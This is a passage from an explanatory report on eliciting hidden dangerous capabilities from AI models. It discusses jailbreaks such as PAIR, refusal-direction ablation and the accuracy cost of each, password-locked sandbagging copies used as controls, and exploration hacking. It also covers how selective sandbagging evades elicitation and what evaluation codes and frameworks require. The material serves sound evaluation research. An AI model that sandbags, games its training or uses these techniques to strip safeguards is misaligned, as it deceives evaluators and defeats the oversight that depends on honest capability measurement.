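Like tendencies, skills such as planning a long project, noticing a failed step or using tools reliably can probably be learned from many sources, including software projects and repair manuals, so a filter that removes virology will leave them largely intact. A model can also have knowledge of a domain but lack these skills. gpt-oss failed its hacking challenges mostly for this reason, not for lack of security knowledge.

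Recovery speed is harder to interpret when a model lacks a skill the task requires. An article about a railway cannot teach a model which gene makes a virus more transmissible, but training on long programming tasks might teach it to plan, and better planning could raise its score on a laboratory task. Part of that gain would be new ability, even though the training contained no biology. For tasks that need many steps, an evaluator should keep the unrelated training very short or use examples that don't exercise the skill in question, because otherwise a gain may show only that the skill was easy to teach.

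Missing skills also affect risk differently from missing facts. A user can supply a missing fact in the prompt, but not the ability to carry out a month-long project, although a capable person or a second model might do the planning instead.

Evidence about larger models is thin, even for factual knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, but they also warn that models that learn efficiently might pick up the filtered material from only a few examples that the filter missed. The gpt-oss comparison involved much larger models, but it tested only a partial cut in biology data and found little effect. None of these experiments measured long-horizon planning.

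Several leading developers say they filter their training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the effect. Without those details, an outside evaluator can't assume that filtering explains a low score and has to consider suppression too.

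## Checking the procedure and reading a negative result

When a domain-agnostic method produces no gain, either the model lacks the ability or the method failed to bring it out. To help tell these apart, an evaluator can check that the method didn't damage the model, that the method can recover an ability deliberately hidden in a copy of the model, and that the test has enough questions to detect a gain. If all three checks pass, the negative result makes a hidden ability less likely, but how much less depends on how the model might be hiding it.

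### Damage

A method can reveal an ability and damage the model at the same time, and the two effects can cancel out. Suppose a model scores 50% on a virology test but would score 60% if its ability were not suppressed. If the method removes the suppression but also makes the model get a sixth of those correct answers wrong, the score stays at 50% and the evaluator sees no change.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy models lose when someone gets around their refusals. They needed questions with known answers and models whose original ability they knew, so they made Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless questions about biology and school mathematics. They then tried eight jailbreaks and calculated the "tax" of each as

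T = (B − J) / B

where B is the original model's accuracy and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers.

The 70-billion-parameter model originally got 93.9% of the mathematics problems right. Under PAIR, a jailbreak in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target complies, the tax reached 91%, so only about 8% of its answers were correct. A jailbreak's tax had no clear relation to how often it ended refusals, and the tax was not lower for larger models. An evaluator who only counts refusals could therefore choose one of the methods that reduce accuracy most.

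The result also held for a commercial model's own safety training. The researchers reworded mathematics problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. PAIR and a related jailbreak got the model to answer over 99%, but its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on the same problems reworded to involve unicorns and magic potions, so strange wording alone did not cause the loss.

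Fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy, which is encouraging for anti-refusal training. But the researchers fine-tuned on correct answers from the same subject the model was refusing. Training on other subjects might do more harm, as it did in the auditing game, where anti-refusal training lowered most scores.

Removing the refusal direction usually lowers performance less than the worst jailbreaks do, but the loss varies widely between tests. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared automated tools on several small models. In the worst case, one tool lowered Yi-1.5-9B's score from 70.9% to 52.1% on the mathematics problems but only from 68.0% to 66.5% on MMLU. Another tool slightly raised the same model's mathematics score. An evaluator who tested only on MMLU would have missed nearly all of the damage from the first tool.

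Mathematics is not always the most sensitive test either. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports no statistically significant loss on the same mathematics problems at any strength of ablation. At a setting where the model still refused 49% of the time, the score on a test named for combat medics barely changed, while the score on one named for the C-130 transport aircraft fell by 16.2%. The percentage loss on one test is therefore not a safe correction for the target score.

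Newer models show a similar spread. In Young's November 2026 comparison of 42 edited models, the average change across five general tests ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. A variant of one edit, adapted to Gemma-4-31B's architecture, lowered that model's score by 21.4 points. Editing tools usually guard against damage by comparing the edited and original models' probabilities for the first token of harmless answers. This measure had no correlation with the loss of ability (−0.03). Comparing probabilities over whole answers tracked the loss better (−0.48), but not well enough to replace testing the model.

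The best check for damage is a harmless test that resembles the target test in everything but subject. For a virology task that requires long reasoning and laboratory software, an evaluator could use a plant-breeding task with the same requirements that the model never refused. Reading some of the answers also helps, because a grader could mistake a cut-off answer for ignorance. In Young's comparison, about two-thirds of the edited models' non-refusing answers reached the 512-token limit.

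The evaluator should also confirm that the method had its intended effect. Those 42 edited models still refused 31.5% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 80.2% for the originals. If a model still refuses a third of the questions, an unchanged score is weak evidence about whether it could answer them.

### A positive control

An undamaged, compliant model may still have a suppressed capability, so the evaluator needs to know whether the method can find one. The most direct test is to suppress a harmless capability in a copy of the model and try to recover it.

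The setup in *The Jailbreak Tax* can serve as a control for refusal. Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 10,000 examples that paired biology questions with varied refusals, and did much the same for mathematics. They then checked that the models kept their other abilities. The smaller Llama scored 88.5% on easy competition mathematics before it learned to refuse biology and 87.0% afterwards. An evaluator can do the same with a copy of the model under test, apply the elicitation method without any biology data, and measure how much of the original biology score returns.

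This control covers only refusal. To represent sandbagging, the evaluator needs at least two password-locked copies:

- A broad copy underperforms in many subjects, including some that supply the elicitation data.
- A selective copy underperforms in one harmless subject and does its best in all the others.

The selective copy's locking data needs to include good answers from the other subjects. Without them, the lock may spread to those subjects, as it did when Greenblatt and colleagues left one subject out, and the copy would be another broad sandbagger. The hidden subject should also be about as far from the elicitation data as the real target is. For example, if the evaluator plans to train on physics and law before testing virology, recovering hidden chemistry after training on physics would be too easy a test.

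The method will most likely succeed on the broad copy and fail on the selective one, given what happened with Cedar and Oak in the auditing game. That outcome would still be useful, because the evaluator could say which kinds of suppression a negative result on the real model covers. If the method fails on both copies, a negative result on the real model is nearly worthless.

A few controls can't establish a high success rate. If the method works on five copies out of five, the 95% lower limit on its true success rate is 0.05^(1/5), or about 55%. To show a rate of at least 90% with the same confidence, it would have to work on 29 out of 29. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports on ten models made over two games, which it says were too few to estimate detection rates.

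A password lock may also be easier to overcome than real sandbagging, so success on the controls is best treated as an optimistic estimate of how well the method would work on the real thing. An evaluator who can't train copies of the model under test could practise on Cedar and Oak, which are public, but would have to assume that the method works equally well on a different model.

### How much 100 questions can show

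A method may work perfectly and still produce a gain too small for the test to register. If a model's true accuracy is q, the standard error of its score on n questions is

√(q(1 − q) / n)

With q = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.05. The 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so a model that scores 50% could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

Comparing two scores is harder because both are uncertain. If the evaluator uses different sets of 100 questions before and after elicitation, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.05, or about 0.07, and the change has to reach about 14 points to be statistically significant. If the model was hiding 10 points and the method recovered all of them, the result would be significant only about 29% of the time. With the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio, the threshold falls to about 4 points, and a 10-point gain would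 almost always be significant.

Using the same questions both times lets the evaluator ignore every question whose result didn't change. In the auditing game, the gain from a password had to be significant on 100 samples under McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that went from wrong to right with the number that went from right to wrong. If 15 answers improved and 5 got worse, the net gain is 10 points and p is about 0.04. If 20 improved and 10 got worse, the gain is the same but p is about 0.10. A method that changes many answers in both directions therefore needs more questions to show that the same gain is significant.

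Tests of long tasks often have far fewer than 100 items, and a capable model may succeed only occasionally. Even if a model fails 100 independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3%, and an attacker who can make 100 attempts at that rate would probably succeed at least once. Refusal rates are also uncertain in small samples. In Young's 2025 comparison, a model refused 2 of 100 prompts, which gave a 95% range of 0.6% to 7% for its true refusal rate.

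Testing on more questions does not remove the variation between runs of the elicitation method. When Young repeated the search for the best edit on two small models with a different random seed, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. An evaluator should therefore run the elicitation several times, report every run, and confirm the highest score on new questions.

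### The chance that something is still hidden

Let p be the chance, before elicitation, that the ability is present but hidden, and s the chance that the procedure would reveal it if it were. After a negative result, the chance that the model is still hiding it is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

This is Bayes' rule. Suppose 300 of 1,000 models hide the ability, so p = 0.3. If s = 0.9, the method exposes 270 of them and misses 30. The evaluator gets a negative result from those 30 and from the 700 models with nothing to hide, so the chance that a model with a negative result has a hidden ability is 30/730, or about 0.04. If s = 0.1, the method misses 270, and the chance is 270/970, or about 0.28, only two percentage points lower than before the test.

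| Chance of a hidden ability beforehand (p) | After a negative result, s = 0.9 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

These inputs are illustrative. An evaluator has to estimate p from what is known about the model, such as whether its developer filtered the training data or applied unlearning, and whether the model has sandbagged before. The estimate of s should come from the positive controls, reduced to allow for small samples. If the method unlocks the capability 90% of the time but the test would detect the gain only 29% of the time, s is about 0.26, and a negative result lowers a prior of 0.3 only to 0.24.

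The value of s depends on the kind of suppression as well as the method. Anti-refusal training might have an s close to 1 for ordinary refusal and close to 0 for a model that quietly gives wrong answers. Fine-tuning on general web pages has a high s for the older kinds of unlearning and probably a low one for selective sandbagging. Since the evaluator doesn't know which kind of suppression is present, it helps to split p among the possible kinds.

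Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the model is hiding the ability through refusal or simple unlearning, where s = 0.9, and a 0.1 chance that it is sandbagging selectively, where s = 0.1. After a negative result, the chance of refusal or simple unlearning falls to about 0.02. The chance of selective sandbagging rises slightly, to 0.11, because the result is stronger evidence against refusal or simple unlearning. The total chance of a hidden ability falls from 0.30 to 0.14, but most of that is now selective sandbagging, which the method rarely detects, so repeating the method would hardly reduce it.

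### Why three failures are not three pieces of evidence

An evaluator might try anti-refusal training, direction ablation and fine-tuning on unrelated text, and find nothing each time. If each method had s = 0.5 and they failed independently, the chance that all three would miss a hidden ability would be 0.5³, or 0.125, and the probability that the model has one would fall from a prior of 0.3 to about 0.05. If all three methods fail on the same models, the second and third results add no information, and the probability stays at 0.18, where it was after the first.

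The truth is probably closer to the second figure. Anti-refusal training and direction ablation both act on refusal, so neither is likely to help with a model that isn't refusing. All three methods also assume that the suppression can be weakened from outside the target domain. That assumption fails for a selective sandbagger, and Oak resisted both anti-refusal training and training on other tasks.

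The methods may also share a test and a grader. If this shared software rejects correct commands because of a formatting error, every method will appear to fail. Researchers can detect this by using the same software to test a model known to do the task well, or a person's correct solution.

Further attempts are more informative when they would fail for different reasons. For example, putting the relevant documents in the prompt can reveal circuit breaking, and training on harmless tasks with the same tools may reach a lock that only operates when those tools are present. Recording which method recovered which control is also useful, because two methods that always succeed and fail on the same copies should count as one.

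### What a gain shows

If the method raises the score from 30% to 55% on fresh questions, the risk assessment should use the higher figure, whatever the reason for the gain. That figure is still a minimum, because a better method might raise the score further.

The gain doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, because generic training can also raise an honest model's score, as happened with some benign models in the auditing game. Such training can teach a model to follow the answer format, write longer solutions, use its tools correctly or guess better on multiple-choice questions. A rapid rise after training on unrelated text makes suppression a more likely explanation, but the evaluator first has to subtract ordinary improvement from the gain.

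To estimate that improvement, the evaluator can give the same treatment to a comparable model that isn't hiding the ability, ideally one that never learned it. If f is the chance that such a model shows a gain, the chance that a gain reflects a hidden ability is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.3, s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, this is 0.66, so a gain would be decent evidence of suppression but far from proof. Where the gain occurs also matters. A rise of 15 points in virology and 2 points in every neighbouring subject suggests that something was lowering virology scores specifically, while a rise of about 10 points everywhere looks more like ordinary improvement or the removal of a broad tendency to make too little effort.

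Ordinary improvement also changes how to interpret a negative result, because the earlier formula assumes that a model with nothing hidden never gains. Allowing for f, the probability of a hidden ability after a negative result is p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)). With s = 0.1 and f = 0.2, a prior of 0.3 rises to 0.33. At these values, the method is more likely to improve a model with nothing hidden than to expose a hidden ability, so a lack of improvement is weak evidence that an ability is hidden.

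### What to try next without target-domain data

If the controls show that the method can't detect selective suppression, the most promising step is to train on harmless tasks close to the target. An evaluator worried about computer intrusion could use ordinary system administration, debugging, and network repair tasks, with the same command-line environment and command format as the target tasks. For virology, the evaluator might use planning and troubleshooting experiments with harmless organisms. These tasks may trigger suppression that physics questions don't. They may also teach the model skills it lacked, so the evaluator should keep the training short and train a reference model the same way.

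Reinforcement learning is another option if a person or program can judge the results. For example, a program can check whether a model has broken into a deliberately vulnerable machine. This trains the model on the target domain, but nobody has to write dangerous worked answers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* suggests reinforcement learning for open-ended work and for reasoning models.

The paper also warns of exploration hacking, in which a model underperforms so consistently that training never finds a good attempt to reward. An evaluator can check for this by measuring how often attempts earn a reward. If none of several thousand attempts earns one, the training has tested very little.

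Outside evaluators will often get further if they ask the developer for help. A developer can supply a helpful-only version of the model, a checkpoint from before unlearning or safety training, and an exact account of what it removed from the training data. If the developer has demonstrations it can't share, its own staff could run the on-task training while the evaluator chooses the settings and inspects the scores. This requires some trust, but a single good demonstration may help more than any amount of unrelated data.

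If none of this is possible, the evaluator should call the result inconclusive for the kinds of suppression that the controls didn't cover. "We found no hidden ability, and our method recovered abilities hidden by refusals and broad sandbagging but not by selective sandbagging" is much more useful to a decision-maker than the first clause alone.

### What codes and frameworks require

The most detailed official text is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025 as part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its appendix on model evaluations requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least state of the art, and to minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, such as by sandbagging. It lists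 fine-tuning, prompt engineering, tools and extra computing power at test time among the possible techniques.

Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and must test it with tools like those it will have in normal use. If a plausible attacker could download the weights and train on biology papers, generic fine-tuning alone would not meet the first requirement. But the section on elicitation doesn't prescribe a method, require a positive control or set a minimum recovery rate, so developers have a lot of room to decide what counts as state of the art.

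Other parts of the appendix would help an evaluator with the checks above:

- Evaluations must have internal and external validity and be reproducible.
- Evaluation teams must have adequate access, including, where appropriate, to activations and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists.
- Teams must receive relevant information about the training data and past results, as appropriate.
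- They must have enough time, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most risks and methods.
- They must have the engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that could artificially lower a score.

Independent outside evaluators are entitled to the same kind of access and resources. Developers must appoint them, with two exceptions: when the model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe, and when an early search finds nobody qualified. These requirements apply to the full risk assessment, which signatories must carry out at least before putting a model on the market. Lighter tests at other times don't have to meet them.

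Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' public reports with the Code's requirements on elicitation. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and scoring a model on five attempts at each question. Such measures reduce ordinary under-elicitation but would do little against a model that sandbags on every attempt. METR's (2025) sample framework, a non-binding template derived partly from the Code, includes state-of-the-art elicitation and safety margins.

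Developers' frameworks give more guidance on how to treat the result than on how to get it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), its public framework under both the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI, treats one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This policy is sensible when s is low, because it requires more than a weak negative result to conclude that a model is below the threshold.

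The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists "research categories" for which the company was still developing threat models and elicitation techniques. Sandbagging is one of them, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing another version.

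The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 says the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. It instead recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their models are safe. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what good risk assessment looks like. It also warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, the policy says, developers should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

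OpenAI applied the "cannot rule out" standard in August 2026 to Astra, its then-unreleased model. It reports in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. The evaluations had found significant advances. The standard is harder to apply when every test comes back negative, because the developer has to decide how small the remaining chance of a hidden ability must be before it counts as ruled out.
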